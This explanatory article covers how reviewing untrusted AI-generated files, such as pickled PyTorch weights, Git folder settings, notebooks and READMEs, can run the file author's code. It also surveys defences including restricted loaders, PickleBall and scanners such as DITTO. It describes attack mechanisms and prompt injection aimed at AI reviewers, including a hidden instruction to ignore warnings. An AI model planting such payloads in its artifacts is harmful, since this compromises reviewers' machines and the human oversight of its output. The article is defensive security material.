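# How inspecting untrusted AI-generated files can execute them

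## Why reading a file can run code

Many ordinary ways of inspecting a file, such as loading it, previewing it or checking it for errors, can make the recipient's computer run instructions chosen by the file's maker. This is a risk when the file is untrusted, meaning the recipient has no good reason to rely on its maker. People are usually advised to look at such files before using them. For decades that advice mostly concerned email attachments and downloads, but AI systems now also produce untrusted files in bulk, including trained models, datasets, source code, notebooks and reports.

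Some AI safety plans have people or trusted models check an untrusted model's output before anyone uses it. These plans assume that checking the output is harmless.

An *artifact* is any file or folder that an AI system hands over, and the *reviewer* is the person, program or AI model that examines it before use. *Code execution* means that the reviewer's machine runs instructions that the artifact's author chose. *Credentials* are the passwords, tokens and keys that let a program act on someone's behalf. In many of the published cases, security researchers built the dangerous file themselves to show that it worked, but the mechanisms are the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the file.

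### No program shows a file as it is

A file is a sequence of numbers, called bytes, that a program has to interpret before it can display a picture or a table. The part of the program that turns these bytes into structured data is its *parser*. Many programs do more than parse. A web browser renders a page, which can involve fetching images from other computers and running scripts. A machine-learning library often *deserializes* a file, which means it rebuilds in memory the objects that another program saved. This gives the reviewer a working model, including its layers and functions as well as its numbers.

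In *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"*, Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) argue that every input is a program for the software that reads it. The input determines which changes happen in the software's state and in what order, just as a program does for a computer. An input in a simple format can cause few changes, so a programmer can work out all of them in advance. Nobody can do this for a complicated format with a hand-written parser, because no general method exists for deciding what an arbitrary program will do. Bratus and colleagues therefore want formats kept simple enough for a checker to determine an input's effects by examining it, with nothing more complex than the plain nesting found in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

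Taken literally, the argument applies even to a shopping list opened in a text editor, which "programs" the editor only to draw some letters. In practice, the argument is useful for comparing tools, because a file's author can make a tool do more when the tool has more to interpret.

### Three routes from inspection to execution

Some file formats contain instructions by design. The best-known example in machine learning is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows when it loads the file. In *bpo-37977*, a change to the documentation, Python's developers warn that the pickle module "is not secure". Similarly, a TensorFlow model is a graph of operations that the library executes, and TensorFlow's security policy equates using an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

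Loading a model file can run code even when its format looks like plain data. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined how five popular machine-learning frameworks save and load models. Two of the formats, one from Keras and one from Skops (a library for saving scikit-learn models), describe a model in JSON. The loader turns this description back into live Python objects and functions, so safety depends on how strictly it checks what it rebuilds. The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in these two loaders, each of which allowed code execution, and the maintainers have since fixed them. During the disclosures, Google's security team wrote that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

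Users seem to treat the Keras option "safe mode" as a security boundary, although Google's security team had declined to do so. In a small study, Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models two Keras scripts that differed only in whether safe mode was on. Of the 53, 44 worried about code execution when it was off, but only 8 did when it was on.

The second route works even if nothing is wrong with the file under review. Many tools look in the surrounding folder for settings, and some settings name a program to run. Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, has a performance setting whose value is a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. When they start, coding agents, which are AI programs that read, write and run code, use Git to check for changed files. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code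 before you read it*, relays a report by the firm Manifold Security of eight flaws across seven command-line agents. Each flaw let a folder's own Git settings run a command on the developer's machine, outside the agent's protective sandbox. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the folder.

Even a user who answers such a prompt carefully can be at risk. Datadog Security Labs tested what happens after a user says yes and found ways for a folder's code to run in Codex and Claude Code before the user types a first request. These methods required neither a response from the AI model nor approval for a shell command.

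The third route is a mistake in the parser. llama.cpp, a program for running language models, reads weights from GGUF files, which include the dimensions of their tables of numbers. The program multiplies these dimensions to calculate how much memory to reserve, then copies the data in. If the dimensions are too large, the product can exceed the biggest number the program can store and wrap round to a small one, like a car's odometer. The program then reserves too little memory, and the data overwrites whatever is stored next to the reserved space. This is *memory corruption*, and an attacker who controls which data is written where can sometimes use it to take over the program.

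Two recent flaws in llama.cpp follow this pattern. Each has a CVE, an identifier used in public catalogues of known vulnerabilities. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), a crafted file could make the program calculate a size of about four megabytes when the true size was in exabytes. Build b7824 fixes this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes an overflow that writes at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the reserved memory. This flaw existed because an earlier fix to the same source file had missed some places, and build b8146 fixes it.

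An overwrite like this does not by itself give an attacker control of the machine. GCVE lists code execution only as a potential result, and Bratus and colleagues noted in 2014 that operating system defences had already led attackers to chain several bugs together. The third route therefore generally takes more skill than the first two, in which the software works as designed. But it can affect any file format, because every format needs a parser. Under llama.cpp's security policy, users should always open untrusted models in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine.

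Inspecting an artifact can do damage even if no code runs, because a tool that follows a reference in it can expose private files or contact a server. HDF5, a format for scientific data, lets one file point to data stored in another. According to Elastic's reconstruction of the intrusion described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a dataset file used this feature to expose local files and secrets before the attacker had run any code. A previewer that fetches a remote picture exposes less, but it still reveals to the picture's owner that somebody has opened the document, and from which network address.

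### Review actions in order of how much they interpret

The things a reviewer might do with an artifact fall into a rough order.

| Action | What the tool does | What could let the author run code |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Computes a fingerprint from the bytes without regard to their meaning | Almost nothing |
| Showing raw bytes | Prints each byte as a number | Almost nothing, provided the bytes themselves never reach the terminal |
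| Parsing | Works out fields, lengths and nesting | A bug in the parser |
| Rendering | Lays out text, pictures and active content for display | Scripts in the document, or a bug in the renderer |
| Importing | Brings code or saved objects into a running program | Normal operation: importing a Python module runs its statements |
| Building | Follows the project's own steps for assembling or installing it | Normal operation: the steps may include scripts |
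| Running | Starts the program | Normal operation |

The same file can sit at several levels, depending on the tool used to read it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that Python has a module that prints the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Using that module counts as parsing, while opening the file with the ordinary pickle loader runs the instructions and so belongs with importing.

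The name of a command is a poor guide to its level. With the setting described above, asking Git for the status of a folder runs a program, even though it sounds like reading. Digregorio and colleagues found that in versions of Skops before 0.13.0, creating a model card (a page of documentation about a model) caused the library to load the model, in some cases through a pickle-based loader and without a warning. According to Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust*, even the company's security scanner may execute code on the user's computer while examining a codebase for vulnerabilities, for example by calling package managers to learn which other packages a project needs.

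### One folder, five files

Suppose a coding agent trains a small text classifier and gives a reviewer a folder containing a weights file, a configuration file, a Python package, a notebook and a README. The reviewer wants to know whether the work is sound.

Listing the file names in an untrusted folder is harmless in practice. Opening the folder in a code editor or pointing a coding agent at it may not be, because either may act on settings inside. Microsoft's editor VS Code has a Restricted Mode for this reason. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* explains that this mode prevents code in an opened folder from running automatically.

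How loading a weights file can run code depends on its format. If the agent saved the weights as a pickle, the author's first chance to run code comes when the reviewer loads them with an unrestricted loader. If the file holds only numbers and labels, loading it can run the author's code only through a parser bug.

The configuration file is probably a page of JSON, and reading it as text doesn't run any code. Code can run when a library uses the file to set up the model. A configuration can refer to custom Python code stored in the same folder, and *transformers*, a widely used library for loading models, will run that code if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) notes that the code then has the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. A reviewer who read the configuration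 but not the Python file would miss the code that runs.

Reading a package's source code in a plain viewer is generally safe, but importing the package to list its functions runs its code. Installation may run some of that code earlier, and so may a dependency check, as the Snyk warning implies.

Notebooks are a harder case because they mix text, code and the saved results of earlier runs. The code runs only when the reviewer runs it, but the saved results appear as soon as the notebook opens, in a part of the page where JavaScript, the scripting language of web pages, can run. The stated goal of Jupyter, the project behind the most common notebook software, is that opening someone else's notebook should never execute code. The software therefore strips dangerous parts from untrusted HTML and blocks untrusted JavaScript. It trusts saved results only if the current user produced them or has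 explicitly marked the notebook as trusted. Unless the filtering has a flaw, nothing in an untrusted notebook can execute until the reviewer runs a cell or marks the notebook as trusted.

A README is normally a text file with light formatting marks. It can't affect a human reviewer's machine when shown as plain text. A README rendered as a page may contain HTML and scripts, which the renderer has to remove. Jupyter never trusts HTML or scripts in formatted text, regardless of who wrote it. An AI reviewer is at risk even from plain text, because the words are input to the model and may influence what it does next. If the model can also run commands, a README that contains no code could lead to code execution.

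### What the reviewer stands to lose

*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers got their own code running on CodeRabbit's production server in January 2025. CodeRabbit is a service in which an AI model reviews proposed changes to code. As part of a review, it also ran conventional checking tools, including one for the Ruby language that did static analysis, which means examining code without running it. This tool took its settings from the folder under review, and the researchers used those settings to run their code.

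The server's memory held credentials for OpenAI, Anthropic and other services, the login for a database on the internal network, and the private key CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub, the code-hosting site. An attacker with that key could have read and changed customers' private code. Amiet puts the reach at one million repositories, the number CodeRabbit advertised. Amiet says that number probably includes repositories on other platforms, so the GitHub key alone may have given access to fewer. Even so, the app had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub.

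CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says the vulnerability arose because the company normally ran such tools in a sandbox but, through an oversight, ran this one outside it. Staff switched the tool off within an hour, replaced the credentials within three and had a fix in place within twelve. They found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

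CodeRabbit's AI reviewer correctly warned in a comment that the researchers' code was a critical security risk, but the warning did not protect the reviewer's own machine, where the code was already running.

Code that runs on the reviewer's machine can also compromise the verdict, by altering the report or swapping the artifact after the check. If the reviewer is an AI, the artifact's author may not need code to influence the verdict. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell developers to assume that anyone who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. This is a cautious design rule, not a measurement of how often such attacks succeed, but it is relevant here because the artifact's author wrote almost everything the reviewing model reads.

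A tool can also report accurately on what it reads and still miss what another program will load. Bratus and colleagues describe a flaw in Android phones in which one program checked the signature on an app's compressed archive and a second program installed it. The two programs parsed the archive differently, so the phone could install content that nobody had signed. Reviewers run the same risk when they inspect an artifact with one tool and pass it to colleagues who load it with another.

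## Model weights saved as pickle

PyTorch, one of the most popular machine-learning libraries, saves models with pickle by default. An AI agent that trains a network in PyTorch and saves it with the default settings therefore gives the reviewer a file that contains instructions as well as weights. Tracing those instructions one at a time shows what loading the file can do and what a safer loader has to prevent.

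### The pickle virtual machine

Python runs the instructions in a pickle with a small interpreter, the pickle virtual machine. The interpreter keeps its working values on a *stack*, where instructions add or remove values at the top. It reads the instructions once, in order, and cannot loop or branch. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the top value on the stack as the loaded object.

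Most instructions only put numbers and text on the stack or group them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) singles out three kinds of operation that matter for security: importing, calling and altering. An import instruction such as GLOBAL fetches a named function or class from Python and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. SETITEM writes an entry into an existing object. BUILD restores an object's saved state, and if the object's class has its own method for doing this, BUILD calls it.

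A harmless example is the complex number 3+4i. Python has a built-in class for complex numbers, `builtins.complex`, which takes a real part and an imaginary part. Leaving out some bookkeeping, a pickle of 3+4i works like this:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, with the top on the right |
|---|---|
| Import `builtins.complex` | `complex` |
| Push 3.0 | `complex`, 3.0 |
| Push 4.0 | `complex`, 3.0, 4.0 |
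| Make a pair from the top two values | `complex`, (3.0, 4.0) |
| REDUCE: call `complex` with the pair | 3+4i |
| STOP | Python returns 3+4i |

The file holds the name of a class and two ordinary numbers. The complex number exists only once Python has made the call.

A malicious file can use the same two steps, import and call. The import instruction accepts the name of almost any function Python can find on the machine, including functions that start other programs or delete files, and REDUCE calls it with whatever arguments the file supplies. The ordinary interpreter does not check whether the function is related to models. Hugging Face explains that a pickle can only refer to functions that already exist, but this limits an attacker very little, because some of Python's built-in functions run text as code, and that text can be a program of any length. Loading a pickle is therefore equivalent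 to running a program that the file's author wrote.

The call happens during loading, before the reviewer has an object to inspect, and the load may then finish normally. In a Hugging Face demonstration, a pickle with an added instruction printed a message and then returned the original data intact. An attacker's code can also run later, when somebody uses the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou et al., 2025) describes how an attacker could arrange this by replacing one of the model's own methods.

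### From archive to model in torch.load

PyTorch opens saved models with `torch.load`. Qin and colleagues divide its work into three stages: finding the pickle inside the file, interpreting it, and assembling the resulting objects into a model.

A PyTorch file is usually an archive, so an inspector must first find the pickle inside it. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the library has written ZIP archives by default since version 1.6.0. An entry named `data.pkl` holds the pickle, and a folder named `data/` holds the raw numbers that make up the weights. These numbers take up nearly all of a large model's file, and Python does not interpret them as instructions.

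During the second stage, the interpreter runs the instructions in `data.pkl`. A typical file builds a dictionary that links the name of each layer's weights to a *tensor*, PyTorch's term for a table of numbers. To make a tensor, the pickle calls a PyTorch function that combines some of the raw numbers with a shape. Even a harmless file makes many such calls, so a safer loader can't forbid all function calls.

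`torch.load` returns whatever the maker saved. PyTorch recommends saving only the dictionary of weights, called a *state dict*. The recipient then creates the network from source code and copies the weights in. Some people save the whole network object instead, which takes more functions to load because the network's own classes must be rebuilt too.

### How common pickled models are

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories (project folders) on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All dated from July 2025 to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. The most popular of the 929 belonged to OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads. NVIDIA and IBM had published others.

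Hugging Face's own scanner had given no valid result for 1,266 suspected files, so the researchers checked more than the file names. They tested how the files load, in some cases by opening them in an isolated container, and found that 580 did not need pickle.

Kellas and colleagues had reported a much higher share, 44.9%, for March 2025, but they counted repositories of every age and identified formats by file extension, so the two figures do not show a fall from 45% to 9%. More likely, publishers of new models mostly choose other formats while many older pickled models remain in use. In the earlier study, repositories containing pickles drew about 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those went to repositories that also offered the model in safetensors, a format that stores only weights, so many users may never have loaded the pickle.

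Both studies describe what people publish on Hugging Face. Pickles could make up a larger share of the models that AI agents hand over directly, since an agent that keeps PyTorch's default save format will produce a pickle.

### PyTorch's weights_only mode

A *restricted loader* permits only certain operations while it rebuilds objects. It usually refuses any function or class that isn't on an *allowlist*. PyTorch added a restricted loader in version 1.13, in 2022, as an option called `weights_only`, which was off by default for more than two years.

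The default changed in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025, according to Weekly Project News. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change in November 2024 in *BC-Breaking Change*, citing a recent incident in which a ByteDance intern attacked the training of large models, partly by planting code in checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's state.

With `weights_only` on, PyTorch uses its own version of the pickle interpreter. When this interpreter reaches an import instruction, it looks up the name in an allowlist instead of importing anything, and stops with an error if the name is missing. REDUCE can call only functions on the list, and BUILD works only on a few types of object. Qin and colleagues reproduce the list from version 2.13.0, which consists mostly of tensor types, number formats and functions for rebuilding tensors. It also includes a few general Python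 classes, such as `complex`, so a PyTorch file containing a complex number still loads.

Users can add names to the list. They can also turn the restriction off for a single load, whatever the default is, so somebody else's loading script may load a file without it. A reviewer who runs such a script can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which makes every call to `torch.load` in that Python process use the restricted mode, even if the script turns it off.

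The setting does not affect libraries that load pickles in other ways, and the new default has not ended this kind of vulnerability in software built on PyTorch. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* described a flaw in a popular collection of image models that allowed a malicious checkpoint to run code. Version 1.0.26 of the collection fixes it.

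### Two flaws in the restricted mode

According to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), a flaw in PyTorch let a file run code even when it was loaded with the `weights_only` restriction, which PyTorch's documentation once treated as safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) classes the flaw as deserialization of untrusted data and lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected, with a fix in version 2.6.0.

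Published explanations of the cause differ. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025), who say they discovered the flaw, trace it to TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's program as well as its weights. They found that `torch.load` accepted TorchScript files in restricted mode, and eventually used this to run code. In a comment on a Fedora bug report opened by Hanwate (2025), *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*, Alexander Lent writes instead that `torch.load` still loaded an old type of archive, known as tar, by an unsafe method even when the user had asked for the safe one. The patch that Fedora adapted for its older PyTorch version makes restricted mode refuse tar files.

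The discoverers know best what they reported, but PyTorch may well have had both gaps. Either way, the flaw was in the first stage of loading, where `torch.load` recognised a different kind of file and passed it to code that the allowlist did not govern. The allowlist itself did not fail. The adapted patch covers only tar files, so upgrading to 2.6.0 or later is safer than relying on it.

The flaw also affected vLLM, a program for running language models. Its developers had turned on `weights_only` in response to an earlier report about malicious models, but according to Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, this did not solve the problem for anyone using vLLM with PyTorch older than 2.6.0.

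CVE-2026-24747 is instead a memory corruption flaw, like the two in llama.cpp. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted interpreter allowed SETITEM to act on objects other than dictionaries and did not check that the amount of data a file declared matched the amount in the archive. A crafted file could therefore corrupt memory and potentially run code without calling a forbidden function. The flaw affects versions before 2.10.0, which fixes it.

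Checking names against a list can't prevent this kind of attack, because permitted operations can still handle their data unsafely. SecWest's *AI Security at Scale* describes the general pattern, in which every field in a file can be valid by itself while two fields are unsafe in combination. For example, if a file declares a length of a thousand numbers but the block holds only ten, a program that trusts the declared length will read or write far beyond the end of the block.

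On October 27, 2025, three months before the advisory appeared, PyTorch added a description of the mode's limits to its documentation. It warned that memory corruption may still be possible and that the mode does not protect against denial of service, in which a file makes a program crash or use up the machine's resources. It also warned that a file can load without trouble and still produce an unexpected object that corrupts memory later, in the user's own code.

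Old versions can stay in use long after a fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. Trixie's package is based on PyTorch 2.6.0, so it has the safer default and the fix for the 2025 flaw but not the fix for the 2026 one. A reviewer who relies on `weights_only` needs to check both the setting and the installed version.

### PickleBall

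PyTorch's allowlist is the same for every model, which causes trouble for libraries that define their own kinds of network. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories whose models were available only as pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class not on the list. Many of the missing names came from well-known libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical tables.

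Their own loader, PickleBall, uses a separate policy for each type of model. This approach assumes that a harmless pickle needs only the functions and classes used to build that type of model, and that the library's source code largely reveals what these are. Someone who wants to load a model from flair, a text-analysis library, can work out a policy from flair's code before opening the model file. They don't need the program that trained the model, which publishers rarely release.

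PickleBall starts by examining the definition of the expected model's class. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall lets pickles import and call that function, then examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself, then examines the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes, which are the values its objects hold. It repeats this procedure once for each new class it finds, until none are left.

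The result is two lists, one of names that a pickle may import and a much shorter one of functions that it may call. For YOLOv11, a family of image-recognition models, PickleBall lets a pickle import 1,816 names but call only 61 functions. The pickle can create objects from the other imported classes but cannot call them as functions.

PickleBall cannot always tell what type a value will have, because Python determines types at run time. As a result, it sometimes fails to allow a class that a benign model needs. To reduce the number of benign models this blocks, the loader replaces an object that has a forbidden name with an inert placeholder, and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Twelve flair models loaded this way because the missing objects were training records that the finished models never used.

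Working out a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added less than half a millisecond to a typical load. The researchers still had to make small edits to some libraries by hand so that their analysis tool could read them, and they supplemented the policies with PyTorch's own allowlist.

PickleBall's developers tested it on 84 malicious models and 252 benign ones from 16 libraries. Other researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the developers built the other two. PickleBall blocked all 84 under every policy it had produced. Of the benign models, 201 (79.8%) loaded under PickleBall and gave the same output as they did without restrictions. PyTorch's `weights_only` mode loaded 157 (62.3%).

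| Library | Benign models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The overall percentages depend heavily on which libraries the researchers included. Without the two YOLO families, PickleBall's success rate would be 96%. PyTorch's mode loaded either all of a library's models or none of them, so its rate would also change with the choice of libraries.

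Of the 51 models that PickleBall refused, 44 came from the YOLO families. Kellas and colleagues attribute these failures to inconsistent naming, in which a model refers to a class by a shorter name than the one in the policy. Qin and colleagues point out that many YOLO models also call `getattr`, a Python function that fetches any part of an object by name and that attackers can use too. A list of equivalent names might solve the naming problem, but permitting `getattr` would make the loader less safe.

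The remaining seven refusals had more varied causes. Three PyAnnote models and one flair model used training records that PickleBall's policy did not cover. Another PyAnnote model needed a class that the library keeps only for compatibility with old files. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but opened a second pickle while producing speech. PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module, so it applied its policy to that file too and blocked it.

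### Refusing good models and admitting bad ones

Loading a malicious model can give its author the reviewer's credentials, while refusing a harmless one only wastes time. A strict loader therefore looks clearly better, even though most of the files it refuses will be harmless. Qin and colleagues examined 706 pickle-based files that Hugging Face had either failed to scan or labelled unsafe, and found no malicious behaviour in any of them.

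However, a refusal protects users only if they don't override it. PyTorch's error message says that loading the file again without the restriction "will likely succeed", but warns users to do this only if they trust the source. In the PyTorch forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, the loader had refused a user's model because of a NumPy function that rebuilds ordinary tables.

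Library developers sometimes turn off the protection for all their users. Flair's maintainers turned off `weights_only` so that their models would load. In a copy of the speech library Coqui TTS, a change titled *Fix* did the same "for PyTorch 2.6+ compatibility". These users get no error message and may not know that they have lost the protection. A loader that accepts more harmless models gives people fewer reasons to turn it off, which is the best argument for PickleBall's extra complexity.

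Someone reviewing an AI system's work can reject the file and have the system save the weights again, as a plain state dict or in a format that contains no instructions. Rejecting the file is therefore little trouble, and the reviewer doesn't need to extend the allowlist. People who download a stranger's model often don't have this option.

If a reviewer does extend the allowlist, the names they add are ones the file's author chose. PyTorch has a function that lists the names in a file that fall outside the allowlist, without running the file, but PyTorch cautions that it can miss types created only during loading. Even a complete list would show only what the file needs in order to load. To judge whether the listed functions are safe to call with arguments the author chose, the reviewer has to read their source code.

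A loader that blocks 84 out of 84 malicious models can still be insecure. Even if the 84 were a random sample of attacks, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%. PyTorch's `weights_only` mode also blocked all 84, but every PyTorch version available when Kellas and colleagues published in October 2025 contained the memory flaw that version 2.10.0 later fixed. No file in the sample exploited that flaw.

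An attacker might also combine permitted functions to do something that none of them does alone. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that PickleBall does not rule this out. Researchers have defeated allowlists this way in other software, but neither Kellas and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues knew of a working attack like this on PyTorch's list. Almost all malicious pickles so far have called an obviously dangerous function, probably because many people still load models without restrictions. If restricted loaders become universal, attackers will have more reason to look for such combinations and for further memory flaws.

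## Scanning model files before loading them

A restricted loader checks a file while rebuilding the model, whereas a *scanner* examines the file beforehand and reports anything that looks dangerous. Because a scanner doesn't stop harmless models from loading, it suits websites that host other people's models. Digregorio and colleagues list the checks on Hugging Face: a general antivirus program (ClamAV), a scan of the names that pickles import, a search for leaked credentials, and scanners from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog. They found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning on Kaggle, another large model-sharing site. A file that comes straight from an AI agent isn't scanned unless the reviewer runs a scan.

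### Reading a file or loading it

Some scanners run the file they are checking, but static scanners examine it without running it. The simplest static scanners list a pickle's instructions and collect the names of the functions it would import, which is how Hugging Face's import scan works. Fickling, a tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, works through the instructions in its own imitation of the pickle interpreter. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) describes this as safe for malicious files because Fickling executes the instructions only symbolically, noting each function call without making it.

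ModelTracer, by contrast, loads the file and then analyses a record of what happened. Any malicious code in the file has already run by the time the analysis begins, so such a tool is usable only in a disposable environment. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison of scanners because they considered it unsafe to run locally.

Static scanners carry only the smaller risk of a bug in their own parser.

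### Allowlists, denylists and labels

Most static scanners check the names a pickle imports. ModelScan, from Protect AI, mainly uses a *denylist*, a list of functions to flag. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that this can't work well, because a complete denylist would have to cover the dangerous functions in virtually every Python library. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the site's scanners did not flag it. Fickling instead uses an allowlist and flags any name that isn't on it.

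PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines an allowlist with a denylist. It rates each imported name as innocuous, suspicious or dangerous, and gives the file the rating of its worst import. Hugging Face's labels appear to follow these ratings. "Safe" means that every name is on the allowlist, "caution" that at least one is on neither list, and "unsafe" that at least one is on the denylist.

Of the 8,859 recent files for which Qin and colleagues found a valid result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". All 21 "unsafe" files turned out to be harmless, and most were YOLO models that use `getattr` for ordinary purposes.

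Publishers also notice when scanners wrongly flag their models. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a user asked how to report a wrong "unsafe" warning on a model from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious" and that JFrog's scanner analyses what the code might do. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, but these are alerts, not confirmed attacks.

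A file may also have no label. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, this can mean that the file is waiting for a scan, the scan is still running or the scan failed, so a missing warning does not show that the file passed.

### DITTO and PickleBench

A scanner that checks only function names can't determine whether a model file uses `getattr` to rebuild one of the model's layers or to reach something dangerous. DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, checks how the file uses each function.

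DITTO starts with the loading function that the reviewer would normally use, such as `torch.load`, and intercepts the pickle before Python interprets it. It then imitates the pickle interpreter, but when an operation involves a name outside PyTorch's allowlist, DITTO records the operation without performing it. Next, it traces each recorded operation back to the values that went into it and discards everything else. This cuts the average record from about 255,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) to about 28,000. Finally, a language model uses what is left to classify the file as "likely benign" or "likely malicious", and gives reasons.

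For one malicious model, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to two, in which the file passed a string of the attacker's code to a function that runs text as code.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, their collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious files. They took 83 of the malicious files from the set of 84 used to test PickleBall, leaving out one that they examined, ran in a sandbox and judged harmless. They built the other nine themselves to probe weaknesses in scanners.

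| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | False alarms on benign files | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of flagged files that are malicious, with *recall*, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A perfect scanner scores 1.

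The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could read, which makes the older tools look better than they were. ModelScan labelled seven malicious files safe, and its miss rate of 8.4% implies that it read only 83 of the 92. It therefore flagged 76 of the 92, or 83%. None of the three older scanners could read seven of the nine files that Qin and colleagues had built. Scanners can fail when they read a file differently from the loader, so a reviewer should treat a file as having failed the check if its scan fails.

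Fickling had a 99.5% false-alarm rate in the test by Qin and colleagues, but in a test by its maker, Trail of Bits, it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of clean ones. The two tests probably used different allowlists. Qin and colleagues used the default list, which permits only a few built-in Python names. Trail of Bits had built a longer list for machine learning, which users turn on separately, from 3,000 popular files. The firm's test also favoured Fickling, because the clean files came from Hugging Face, as did the files used to build the list, and the malicious files were made by adding an attack to clean ones.

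DITTO's results depend on which language model makes the final judgement. The main results use DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Qin and colleagues describe the missed files as obvious demonstrations that ran a command without doing real harm. A reviewer would still want to know about them, because the same method that prints a message can also steal a password.

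The default model produced 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of them, its verdict contradicted its own explanation, which described the file as harmless. In the other 13, it lacked the information to rule out an attack.

An artifact's author can also include instructions for the language model. In a preliminary test, Qin and colleagues hid an attack in a long harmless record, along with an instruction to ignore warnings, and DITTO still detected the attack. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. DITTO also gives the reviewer its list of recorded operations, which does not depend on the language model's judgement.

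### SafePickle

In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious pickles by how often each type of instruction appears. If a file contains nᵢ instructions of type i, the classifier receives the fraction fᵢ = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ for every type, but does not receive function names, their arguments or the order of the instructions. The training data came from 648 benign and 79 malicious files collected from Hugging Face. The researchers labelled these files by translating each pickle into equivalent Python code and inspecting the code.

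Ohayon and colleagues' best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On files held back from training, it caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and passed 96.9% of the benign ones. They report an F1 of 90%, against 63% for the best existing scanner. However, the 90% appears to be an average of separate scores for malicious and benign files, while the scanners' figures count only the malicious class. On malicious files alone, the forest's F1 is about 82%, still well above the best scanner's.

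The classifier did much worse on files from other sources. When Ohayon and colleagues tested it on the PickleBall collection, it caught 93% of malicious files but also flagged 39% of benign ones. Those rates imply an F1 score just under 60%, and even the reported F1 of 81% was below PickleScan's 87%.

SafePickle did better on a few difficult cases. It detected all nine files that the researchers had recreated from earlier work on evading scanners, and all five in a set of real malicious models. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of those five. These samples are tiny, though, and Ohayon and colleagues leave testing against files designed to evade SafePickle for future work. SafePickle takes less than a millisecond per file.

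The two evaluations report very different false-alarm rates for ModelScan. Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged every benign file in the PickleBall collection, while Qin and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 4.9% on a benchmark that includes much of the same collection. This may be partly because Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue in ModelScan's output as a detection. Reviewers should therefore test a scanner on their own harmless files, with their own settings, before relying on a published score.

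### The cost of false alarms
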